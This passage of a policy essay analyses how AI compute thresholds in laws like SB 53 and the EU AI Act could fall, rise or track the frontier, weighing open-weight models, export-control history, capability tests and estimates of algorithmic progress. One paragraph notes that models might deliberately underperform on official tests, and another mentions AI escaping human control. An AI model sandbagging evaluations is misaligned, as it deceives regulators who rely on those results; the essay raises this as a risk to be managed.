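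The EU's AI Act has a clause on algorithmic improvements, which has given European developers notice that the compute threshold could change. In California, the Department of Technology reviews SB 53's definitions each year and sends recommendations to the legislature, which has to pass any change. Lowering the threshold would therefore require a new vote, which is what open-source advocates ask for. A lower threshold might still surprise people, because a client who read the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) would expect the threshold to rise. Orrick presents the yearly review as a response to "scope creep", meant to keep only the most advanced models covered as more developers pass 10^26 operations.

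If a legislature writes the whole index into a statute, including its base date and rate, critics can't say that nobody voted on the later thresholds, because legislators will have voted for all of them. But the bill's supporters then have to defend those thresholds at the outset. They can't promise that the law will reach only a handful of companies if the threshold will fall to 10^24 in about four years.

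A published schedule also answers most of the complaint that developers can't plan around a moving threshold, since they can look up next year's number. The statute would have to specify which date's threshold applies to a training run, because at g = 3 the threshold falls by a factor of 1.7 during a six-month run. Planning is much harder if regulators instead adjust the threshold each year to match measured algorithmic progress. Two years from now, a threshold that starts at 10^26 would be at 1.1 × 10^25 if g turned out to be 3, but at 10^24 if it turned out to be 10. A developer planning a run of 5 × 10^24 operations couldn't know whether the law would apply. The drawback of a fixed schedule is that it will drift away from the true rate of progress.

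### Open research and secret methods

Much algorithmic progress comes from research that anyone can read. Howard co-wrote the paper that introduced a three-stage method of training language models, and reported in 2024 that developers still used it. If the threshold is indexed to algorithmic efficiency, published improvements like this become a reason to tighten the law on the community that freely shared them.

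This objection is weak as a complaint about fairness, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is equally dangerous whether its developer learned the training method from a free paper or invented it in secret. Researchers who contribute to a public good by publishing their methods don't earn an exemption for everyone who uses them.

A better argument is that tying the threshold to measured progress gives developers a reason to keep their methods secret. Suppose two companies each find a way to halve the compute that training needs. One publishes its method, other developers adopt it, and regulators measure the progress and lower the threshold for everyone, including the company that published. The other keeps its method secret and trains a more capable model under the old threshold. The incentive for secrecy is probably slight for a single paper, since researchers also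 publish to build reputations and attract colleagues, but it could matter to a large open-weight developer deciding whether to describe its methods in full. Under a schedule set in advance, publishing a method wouldn't move the threshold.

### Whether a threshold can go back up

Open-source advocates also fear that governments rarely undo restrictions. 1a3orn compares the safety movement to the environmentalists who helped stop the construction of nuclear power plants, which produce little carbon. AI law so far gives this fear limited support. President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order within fifteen months, and Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Maldonado notes that New York's legislature removed distilled models from the RAISE Act's definition before the act took effect. Howard's own history of technology includes restrictions that governments later lifted, such as American controls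 on encryption exports.

When a legislature does nothing, as is usual, an indexed threshold keeps falling instead of staying where it is, even if the rate is wrong. If the statute assumes that g is 6 and the true figure is 3, the threshold will be 32 times too low after five years, and the law will cover models much weaker than any it covered at the start. That moves the goalposts, even if the schedule was announced in advance.

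Several open-source groups accept that thresholds should change but want them to rise when the evidence allows. Mozilla (2024) published a letter on SB 1047 written with EleutherAI, a nonprofit that trains open models, and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. They objected that a new state agency would have "broad latitude" to decide which models the law covered, but still asked for regular updates made in consultation with the open-source community and others. They expected startups and universities to pass the original threshold soon, and wanted regulators to loosen the rules as more advanced models proved harmless.

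Some groups outside the open-source movement come closer to accepting a falling threshold. In *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, praises SB 53 for its limited scope but warns that a static threshold will miss powerful new models trained with less compute while still catching older, inefficient ones. It estimates that efficiency doubles every 16 months, which implies a g of about 1.7. At that rate, a threshold would take 4.4 years to fall tenfold. LawAI, a legal research institute, told California's policy advisers that updates should be able to exempt large models that turn out to be manageable, as well as cover smaller ones that have become capable. A formula that can only lower the threshold would not satisfy LawAI or the signatories of Mozilla's letter.

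### Who gains from a wider scope

A law that covers more developers can help the largest ones, which already employ the lawyers and safety specialists that compliance requires. Howard warned in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that regulating AI for safety could centralize power in the few groups able to train large models. Stokel-Walker observes in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (2026) that big American labs are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial lead. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOPs, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

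A company's motive for supporting a rule is poor evidence about whether the rule is needed, and opponents have commercial interests too. In July 2026, Hugging Face, Mozilla, Meta, Microsoft and others signed NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against "premature restrictions on open models". More than 270 organizations had signed by August 3, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). NVIDIA sells the chips used to train and run those models. Still, the effect on competition is real whatever the motives, and it would be the same under an index known in advance. Legislators can reduce that effect by exempting smaller companies from the expensive duties, as the American states do with their revenue tests.

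### Keeping open models at a fixed level

Even if the index were perfectly accurate and announced years ahead, the law would always apply at the same level of capability. If the law's duties made open release impossible, open models would stay below that level for as long as the law lasted, while closed models kept improving. 1a3orn objected to the Center for AI Policy's 85 percent criterion for this reason, calling it an attempt to "permanently crimp open source models beneath GPT-4 levels".

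If the largest training runs use four times as much compute each year and algorithms become three times as efficient, the effective compute of frontier models grows twelvefold a year. Under a fixed threshold, the best permitted open model would gain from better algorithms but not from larger runs, so its effective compute would fall behind the frontier by a factor of four each year, or 64 after three years. If the threshold instead fell in step with algorithmic efficiency, the model would gain from neither, and the gap after three years would be a factor of 1,728. People who agreed to a threshold because they expected open models to keep improving beneath it would no longer get that improvement.

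This prospect worries open-weight developers more than any particular threshold does. Lambert (2026), in *6 months to live for open models*, warned that policy could make them "a permanent second class citizen". The signatories of NVIDIA's letter accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argue that people defending against cyberattacks need models comparable to the attackers'. They want protections tied to demonstrated harms. They take no position on compute thresholds, and nothing in the letter rules out lowering one that only triggers reports.

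Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company has never sought a ban on open-weight models as a category. He wrote that those without dangerous capabilities "are a public good", as quoted by SiliconANGLE. But in Anthropic's statement he doubted that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, especially in biology, where an attacker might act quickly and a defense could take years to deploy. He wanted rigorous testing before release to settle such questions. In response, *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) accused the company of wanting to ban everything that makes those models good.

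A threshold that falls only in line with efficiency gains holds open models at a fixed level of capability. If defenders catch up with that level, the threshold goes on restricting models that have become harmless, and open-source advocates are right to object, however early legislators announced the policy. If defenders don't catch up, keeping those models out of general circulation is the purpose of the law, though it might still fail. *My bets on open models mid 2026* (4o4-ai, 2026) quotes Lambert, who considers bans on open models above a compute threshold "in practice impossible to implement" because another country will eventually train such a model. A falling threshold makes that more likely, since each cut extends the ban to models that more developers abroad can afford to train.

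## Alternatives to lowering: raise the threshold, follow the frontier or measure capability

Some opponents of lowering compute thresholds as algorithms become more efficient think the thresholds should instead rise, or move with the largest training runs, because the least understood dangers appear in those runs. Others think compute no longer identifies dangerous models well enough, whether legislators raise or lower the threshold.

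### Why new capabilities appear at the top

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) analyzes the effects of cheaper training. The number of operations a developer can buy per dollar depends on its chips, and the performance it gets from those operations depends on its algorithms. Improving either lets developers with smaller budgets reach a given level of performance (the access effect) and lets every developer get better performance from its existing budget (the performance effect).

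Suppose that a dangerous capability would cost $1.6 billion in compute today, and that cheaper chips and better algorithms together cut the cost to a quarter each year. A company that spends $1 billion on a training run can reach the capability after one year. One that spends $100 million can reach it after two years, and a university group with $1 million can after six. By then, the first company's $1 billion buys training that would have cost about $4 trillion at the start.

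An efficiency index addresses the access effect, which eventually gives the university group the dangerous capability. Pilz and colleagues share that concern, but they point out that the biggest spenders will reach each new capability first, including the dangerous ones. Nobody knows in advance what those capabilities will be. A threshold near the frontier requires the companies most likely to discover them to check for them, and Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing these companies can address the most severe risks "at least for a time".

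The biggest spenders' lead on a task shrinks once extra performance stops being useful. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so nobody can be far ahead at that task. If helping someone make a known pathogen is a similar task, better frontier models may give defenders little advantage.

A threshold set near the compute of the largest models also misses specialized ones. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 operations to train, a thousandth of GPT-3's training compute. The 2023 executive order had a separate threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether such thresholds make sense for specialized biological tools, which need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models and depend more on the quality of their data.

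### Tying the threshold to the largest runs

A frontier-relative threshold moves with the largest or most capable current models. Heim and Koessler mention two versions, one equal to the compute of the largest model and one set at a tenth of that. Neither requires an estimate of g. The table compares this approach with the others, starting from 10^26 operations and assuming g is 3 and the largest runs grow fourfold a year.

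| Type of threshold | Level after three years | Effective compute allowed beneath it, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency index | 3.7 × 10^24 | The same |
| Fixed | 10^26 | 27 times as much |
| Frontier-relative | 6.4 × 10^27 | 1,728 times as much |

The EU's AI Act may already require a threshold that follows the frontier. It reserves its heaviest duties for models with "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Since the most advanced models keep changing, Heim and Koessler think the Commission would need to move the 10^25 threshold along with them.

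Heim and Koessler give one reason for raising a threshold as the possibility that regulators learn the models it covers are safe. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, proposed a threshold between the compute of GPT-4 and that of the next generation of models. Developers would test every model above it, and if they found nothing dangerous, regulators would raise the threshold again.

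That plan depends on the tests finding no dangerous capabilities, but in cybersecurity they have found substantial ones. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a simulated network with fairly strong security and no planted way in. Two OpenAI models, tested with their safeguards off, broke into it without human help in every completed run. A regulator who had promised to raise the threshold after clean results would have no grounds to raise it now, at least for cyberattacks.

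Heim and Koessler's other reason for raising the threshold is that cheaper chips let more startups and academic groups afford a run above any given level, so regulators have more of them to supervise. Raising the threshold would keep the number manageable, but they acknowledge that regulators who do so for this reason accept more risk.

The model trained with the most compute also isn't always the most capable, so a threshold that follows compute alone can miss some of the most capable models. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 operations to train and GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25. GPT-5 came out a month later and scored slightly higher on Epoch's index of general capability, 150 against 147. A threshold equal to Grok 4's compute would have exempted GPT-5, and a threshold at a tenth of that would have only just covered it. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most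 of its Claude models from that year took less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier.

### How far behind open-weight models are

A frontier-relative threshold stops controlling a capability once it falls some distance behind the frontier. Whether that is safe depends partly on how soon other people get the capability, and for most of them the fastest way is through open-weight models.

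Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measured each open-weight model's lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found a similar delay using the length of the tasks that models can complete. For cyberattacks, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested models directly, while Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an index of cyber skills from Epoch.

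| Source | What it measured | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average, or 6 on a stricter test |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | About 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General capability | 3 months, or 6 for the best American model |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Cyberattack skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, 2026 | Cyberattack skills | 6 to 7 months |

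Epoch AI's two figures rest on different definitions of catching up. For the four-month figure, an open-weight model has caught up once the older closed model is no longer significantly better. For the six-month figure, the open-weight model must score strictly higher. Epoch AI thinks both figures may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and because companies don't release all their best closed models.

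The delay may be longer on the hardest cyber tasks. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyberattacks when it came out, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. Kimi K3 later beat it. The Decoder reports that K3 was still far behind the American leaders when CAISI and AISI tested it on turning flaws in Chrome into working attacks. AISI doesn't treat its 4-to-7-month estimate as a forecast. It measured 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, and it says the new figure can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026.

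### Using the delay to prepare

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, calls this delay an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. Once a frontier model has a dangerous capability, society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can use the interval to prepare. Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability. A government that targets the frontier can keep watching the few companies with enormous computing clusters. If it tries to keep one capability away from everyone for good, it has to watch more and more people as the capability gets cheaper, and after a couple of years some of them may need only a good gaming laptop.

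In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) similarly urge governments to reduce the harm a capability does once it has spread. They say that controlling who builds advanced AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute adds that preventing the spread of nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, although enriched uranium is a physical material that inspectors can look for.

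Toner's argument can be turned into a rule for the threshold. Suppose defenders need D years to prepare for a capability after it first appears. The level of effective compute that is safe today is then whatever the frontier reached D years ago. With the frontier's effective compute growing twelvefold a year, as in the earlier example, the threshold should be

T(t) = F(t) / 12^D

where F(t) is the compute of the largest current run. Since F(t) keeps growing, the threshold rises. It is a twelfth of the largest run if defenders need a year and 1/144 of it if they need two. Heim and Koessler's version, ten times below the largest run, is right if defenders need about 11 months. If defenders never catch up, the formula fails, and the threshold has to follow the efficiency index down instead.

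So people who want to raise the threshold and people who want to lower it could agree on every fact about algorithms and still disagree about D. D probably differs for each danger, and it has to be compared with the delay before open-weight models arrive. If defenders need 11 months and an equally capable open-weight model comes out after six, attackers have five months to use it.

Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, called this overstated because hospitals can't change tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Both could be right, since Hugging Face employs many engineers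 who know these models well, and its success is weak evidence about organizations that struggle to install updates.

Attackers' tools have also improved quickly. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, an AISI simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. By December, OpenAI's models were breaking into a better-protected network. If open-weight models catch up after the usual 4 to 7 months, anyone may be able to download a model with that ability around the middle of 2027. The simulations don't fully reproduce a well-defended company, and The Last Ones had no active defenders. But they suggest that a fixed standard of network security protects less than it did in the spring, and they provide little evidence that defenders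 are gaining an advantage.

In biology, preparation takes longer. Toner's suggestions include stockpiling protective equipment, improving disease monitoring, developing vaccines that work against many viruses, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. The screening rules Toner cites as a model came from the executive order that President Trump revoked. Toner judged that the buffer for known pathogens had already begun, because OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create them. Pilz and colleagues add that a better protein model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. These arguments concern what attackers could do, and neither paper describes a case in which defenders caught up with an AI-assisted biological threat.

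Toner supports temporarily delaying the open release of new capabilities to lengthen the buffer, and worries that very fast progress could overwhelm any preparation. The argument also does not cover the danger that an AI system escapes human control, because people have no experience of adapting to that.

### When anyone can already download the capability

Suppose an open-weight model that is good at finding software flaws has been available for six months, and a second developer trains one that is equally good at it. If the law blocks the second model's release, attackers can still use the first, while researchers and companies lose whatever the second does better. The restriction therefore prevents much less harm than it would if no such model were available, but legitimate users lose nearly as much.

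Open-weight models now take about four to six months to match closed ones on general tests, which is a problem for an efficiency index. If the index started from the best closed models of January 2026, then by late 2026 it would be restricting capabilities that people could already download, and so would every later cut to the threshold.

But a new model can be more dangerous than an equally capable older one. It may be much cheaper to run, which lets an attacker make more attempts. On cyber tasks that both models always solved, AISI found that Opus 4.5, a closed Anthropic model, cost $12.50 a task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, cost 28 cents. A newer model may also be small enough to run on ordinary equipment, or have weaker safeguards. And the argument is stronger against bans than against testing, which may be the only way to find out whether a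 new model adds any danger.

If a fixed threshold fails to catch the first dangerous model because its developer used a more efficient method, this approach can also turn that failure into a reason to let every later model through.

### Two American precedents for raising limits

The United States has raised a computing limit before because computers above it had become widely available. In the 1990s, exporters needed a license to sell computers above a certain speed to many countries. The limit applied to speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), rather than to total operations. According to testimony published by the Senate Homeland Security Committee (2000), the President had revised these controls four times since 1993.

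| Date of change or announcement | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| Before 1996 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The 1996 figures aren't strictly comparable with the later ones because they applied to most exports, with separate limits for military and civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia. The last three figures are for those countries. They come from GAO, which audits the government for Congress, from the Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001), and from GAO's *Export Controls* (2002). The limit rose almost sevenfold in the 17 months after August 2000.

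The government raised the limits because it believed that computers at the old levels had become too common to control. A 1998 GAO report found that the Stanford study behind the 1996 increase lacked evidence for that belief and had not assessed what countries of concern could do with the machines. A later GAO review, *Export Controls*, found that the government had never clearly stated which security interests the limits protected. Without such a statement, nobody could determine how much security the country lost each time a limit rose.

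Buyers could also get around the limits by connecting several slower computers. GAO called MTOPS "an outdated and invalid means" of measuring what other countries could do. This history supports updating a technical limit, but suggests that market availability alone is a poor basis for doing so. A threshold on AI models that rose with the frontier could have the same fault if nobody checked whether the models below it had become safer.

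In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued an export rule for AI models with a compute threshold that could rise over time. The rule, from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), controlled the weights of certain advanced closed models, according to the bureau's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. Companies needed a license to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and officials would start from a presumption of denial, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The rule exempted open-weight models and any closed model that used less compute than the most advanced published open-weight model. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes the second exemption as letting the threshold "float upwards".

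The effective threshold was therefore 10^26 operations or the compute of the best open-weight model, whichever was higher. There is little point in guarding weights that are no better than those anyone can download. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, so the mechanism was never properly tested.

Tying the threshold to the compute of open-weight models might not have worked well, because these models have improved mostly without passing 10^26 operations. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, took an estimated 4.2 × 10^24 operations and scored 146 on Epoch's index. Grok 4 scored one point higher with an estimated 120 times as much compute. DeepSeek's model was too far below 10^26 for its release to move the threshold, so xAI would still have needed a license to export Grok 4's weights, although people anywhere could download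 a model of about the same general ability. The rule would have had to compare capabilities to follow what is freely available.

### What training compute leaves out

An efficiency index would also have adjusted too slowly for that example. At g = 3, a threshold takes 4.4 years to fall by a factor of 120, but only five months separated the two models. Grok 4 got unusually little from its compute, which explains part of the difference. But developers can also now improve a model in several ways that a count of its training operations captures badly.

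Epoch AI and policy writers at Google DeepMind analyzed these methods in 2025. When legislators drafted the EU's AI Act, pre-training made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute, and more of it reliably produced a better model. Training models to reason has changed that. OpenAI probably built o1 from the older GPT-4o, and the writers' best guess is that this took less than 10 percent more compute. With the extra training and longer reasoning before each answer, the model's score on a set of graduate-level science questions rose from 48 to 77 percent. The same amount of extra pre-training would have made almost no difference.

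Distillation causes a different problem, because much of the relevant compute goes into another model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's ability with 3 percent of the compute. A regulator could count the student's training, the operations the teacher used to produce examples, and the teacher's own training. Leaving out the teacher gives a capable student a very low total, but including all of the teacher's compute would put a small university model above 10^26 operations merely because it learned from a very large one.

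Developers also use models to write practice problems, filter training data and grade answers. Generating text to train Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training it. The 2023 executive order left out synthetic data, and even the EU Act doesn't clearly cover the models that grade answers during reinforcement learning, though those models can determine how well the training works.

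Other gains come after training. A model given a web browser, programming tools or more time to work can do things it couldn't do otherwise. In AISI's tests, a model could process up to 100 million tokens during one simulated attack. A legislature could count these operations toward the total, but their number has almost nothing to do with how much they add to the model's ability. For a model with 40 billion active parameters, 100 million tokens take roughly 8 × 10^18 operations, less than a ten-millionth of a 10^26 threshold.

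The 2025 analysis concludes that regulators could keep up by revising the threshold from time to time if only pre-training algorithms had changed. But developers have also changed which kinds of training they rely on, and nobody understands well how these kinds combine, so revising the threshold probably isn't enough. An index needs a single g, but a month of reasoning training may be worth far more than a month of pre-training.

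In 2024, the computer scientist Sara Hooker questioned more broadly whether training compute is a good proxy for risk, and warned that thresholds could soon become obsolete. Heim and Koessler accept that the challenges are real, but reply that Hooker misdescribed the laws, which mostly use compute to choose models for closer examination. A crude measure is adequate for that. Their reply was good in 2024, but it is weaker if the models that most need examination increasingly fall below the threshold.

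### Testing what models can do

A law could attach duties directly to dangerous capabilities, as measured by a test. Regulators would then not need to estimate g, because a model that passed the test would be covered however little compute it took to train. Such a test might look like AISI's cyber work, in which each model gets five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. Of these tasks, 18 need only general technical knowledge and eight need the skills of someone with ten or more years in cybersecurity. AISI then uses longer simulations to check whether the model can carry out a whole attack.

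Legislators still have to choose a passing score, and such scores become outdated too, as the Center for AI Policy's threshold of 70 percent on MMLU did. Test results also depend on the testers' effort. AISI thinks it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly because it didn't tune its setup to get the most out of them. DeepSeek's model refused some tasks until the testers asked again, and would have scored lower if they hadn't.

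Heim and Koessler also warn that it is hard to prove a model lacks an ability, and that a developer could design its model to do badly on the official test. Models might also deliberately underperform. Many developers now train their models to score well on public benchmarks, but they would have a reason to aim lower if a high score brought an audit or blocked a release. The people who set the test would therefore need to keep it secret and change it often.

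Capability tests are limited by when they can be run. A developer can test an open-weight model after training and before publishing the weights, early enough to prevent an irreversible release. But a ceiling on training can't rely on such a test, because the forbidden model would already exist. A company also can't use test results to decide, before a training run starts, whether to guard its weights during the run.

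The EU has a version of this approach alongside its 10^25 threshold. The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, even if it used less compute. It can consider the model's size, its data, how many people use it, and whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union. The Commission could therefore designate an unusually efficient model without lowering the threshold for everyone else. Developers would be less certain about who was covered, but a small company with a harmless model would not have to prove it was harmless just because algorithms had improved.

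### Covering developers instead of models

The 2025 analysis also suggests regulating organizations. A rule could cover all the advanced models of any company that spent more than a certain amount on developing AI. Suppose a company carries out ten runs of 3 × 10^25 operations each in a year. No single run reaches 10^26, but together they use three times that much. A rule based on the company's total would cover it, and nobody would have to decide whether to count a teacher model's compute toward a distilled model when both belong to the same developer.

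Pilz and colleagues' argument fits this approach well because they focus on the companies most likely to discover new dangers. They want those companies to test their models, share what they learn with governments, and give warning before a dangerous capability spreads. These duties make sense for a company whether or not its latest model used more compute than the previous one.

The American states' revenue test still depends on a compute threshold, because it applies only to developers that have already trained a model above 10^26 operations. A developer's budget is a better guide to whether it can afford an audit than to whether its model needs one. A rule based on spending alone would cover large companies with efficient methods but exempt small ones, including a small company that distilled a dangerous model from someone else's. It would also do little about a foreign developer that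 published weights without doing business in the country.

### The case for keeping a cheap first filter

People who want tests instead of thresholds still have to decide which models to test. Transformer argues that examining every new model would ruin startups and waste effort on thousands of models that obviously pose no such danger. Counting users or measuring actual harm would come too late, because both can only be done once a model is in use. Like Heim and Koessler, Transformer would therefore use compute to choose which models to test and base restrictions on the results.

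Transformer probably overstates the cost of the simplest tests. One of AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $85 to run with a closed Anthropic model, so ten runs cost less than $1,000. Building good simulations and paying experts to probe a model and interpret the results is much more expensive, especially in biology. A government institute could build the automated tests once, offer them to everyone, and reserve the expert work for models that do well on them.

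A threshold that only triggers a cheap test can also be much lower than one that triggers an audit, because a model flagged by mistake puts little burden on its developer. That weakens the case for letting the threshold rise. If it rose with the largest training runs, it would miss the efficient models that capability tests are meant to catch. Transformer's article favors a slowly rising threshold for spotting new dangers, but sets aside what to do once those dangers reach smaller models. A legislature that kept compute as its first filter would still have to answer that question and know how quickly the compute required for a dangerous capability is falling.

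## How fast algorithms improve and how well the rate is known

An efficiency index needs a value for g, the yearly efficiency factor. Researchers' central estimates run from about 1.6 to nearly 60. Some of that spread is noise, because AI companies rarely disclose how much compute they used for a model. Researchers have also measured different things, not all of which are useful to a legislator who wants a threshold to keep covering the same capability.

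### The long-run rate

The best-known estimate is that algorithmic efficiency improves about threefold a year. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) gathered more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023, each measuring a model's loss, or prediction error, on one of two standard collections of text. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months, which makes g, the yearly gain, about 2.8. Their 95 percent confidence interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to values of g from 5.3 down to 1.8.

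The real uncertainty is larger. Anson Ho, the paper's first author, reports in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that updated data widen the interval to between 1.5 and 64. The statistical model also assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, which Ho now calls "clearly false". Companies with bigger budgets may also have better methods, and the model can't easily separate the effects of the two. Parker Whitfill argues, in a critique Ho takes seriously, that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower.

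The study covers only pre-training and stops in 2023, before developers began training models to reason. It is good evidence that methods improved quickly for a decade, but weaker evidence about the rate in 2026.

### Estimates from test scores

Other researchers have used test scores instead of loss. A single test is no use over many years, because early models score near zero on it and later ones near 100 percent. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Many of the models had taken some of the same tests, which let the researchers compare models that had taken different ones. They then described each model's capability as

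capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability a developer gains from more compute, and b is the quality of its methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb / k).

To estimate k, the researchers needed families of models trained at several sizes with the same methods and data. Only Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families had enough data, with four models each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so g is exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6.

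That result depends heavily on twelve models. Using Llama 2 alone gives a g of 4, while using Llama 3.1 alone gives 20. The Llama 3.1 estimate is higher because those models gained less from extra compute, so more of the overall improvement has to come from better methods. Across the three families, the estimates range from 1 to 50. Tracking the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models gives a central estimate of 9, with a range of 3 to 40.

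### Catching up with a known capability

Scher, who also worked on MIRI's draft agreement, used a simpler method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher took Epoch AI's compute estimates for models from 2023 to 2025 and the models' scores on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of a dozen score levels, Scher found the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and drew a line through them. The line's slope is the rate at which the compute needed for that score fell.

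The slopes ranged from about 2 to 30,000 times a year. Their median was 16, and their weighted geometric mean, with weights Scher chose by judgment, was 57. Taking other research into account as well, Scher estimates a rate of 20 times a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between 2 and 200.

Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, objected that the result depended heavily on two models. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 and xAI's Grok 3 had used a lot of compute for their ability, so any efficient model that matched them later would make progress look very fast. Scher reran the analysis without them. The average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and Shah withdrew the claim. Shah still prefers the median, because removing probably just one influential model had changed the average by about a quarter.

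The underlying problem remains. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet about a week after Grok 3, and the two fell in the same score band, but Claude took much less compute. The difference arose because Anthropic was more efficient than xAI, not because algorithms improved tenfold that week. Epoch AI notes that the same arithmetic applied to Grok 4 and GPT-5, which came out a month apart, would imply progress of more than 200 million times a year.

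Comparing models from one developer avoids this. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after its Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the compute, which implies that efficiency improved roughly 40-fold per year. That is only one pair, and Scher chose it partly because both models were unusually efficient.

Shah and Scher ended up with fairly similar predictions. Shah predicted that the compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp would fall thirteenfold in the year to September 2026, and Scher predicted a twentyfold fall. Shah expected such test-based figures to overstate real catch-up progress, but agreed that threefold was too low an estimate.

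### Why the estimates differ

Scher measured catch-up progress, the fall in compute needed to match a capability that someone has already reached. Researchers who forecast the most advanced models want to know about progress at the frontier, meaning how much more compute developers would have needed to build today's best model with last year's methods. Nobody can observe this directly, because nobody trained the enormous model that the comparison requires.

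An efficiency index should use the catch-up rate, because if 10^26 operations produced a dangerous capability on the base date, the legislator needs to know how little compute will produce it later. Catching up is often easier than leading, since a developer can copy published methods, train on a stronger model's outputs, or simply be encouraged by knowing that the capability is possible.

The estimated rate can depend as much on which developers are included as on the method. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analyzed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to separate the effects of compute, progress shared by the whole field, and each company's own methods. Shared progress made compute 7.5 times more effective between the first and last parts of that period, or about 3.5 times a year. But the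 least compute any major developer used to reach a fixed, fairly low score fell 50-fold, and with small developers included it fell about 8,000-fold. Spread over the 26 months from January 2023 to the end of the data, those falls are roughly 6-fold and 60-fold a year, close to the central estimates of the Rosetta Stone paper and of Scher's analysis.

A legislator who chooses 60 is therefore relying on the most efficient model anyone has built, while 3.5 reflects the average developer. The average is a poor guide to what the best small developers can do. Mertens and colleagues found that some companies got up to 61 times as much out of their compute as others, and that models from the same company could differ in efficiency by a factor of 40.

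Better data explains part of the gap between loss and test scores. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge contrasts Llama 2, trained mostly on ordinary web pages, with Alibaba's Qwen3, trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Llama 2 is probably better at predicting obscure forum posts, but no benchmark tests that. Some of Qwen3's advantage on benchmarks is real skill, and some comes from training on material that resembles the tests.

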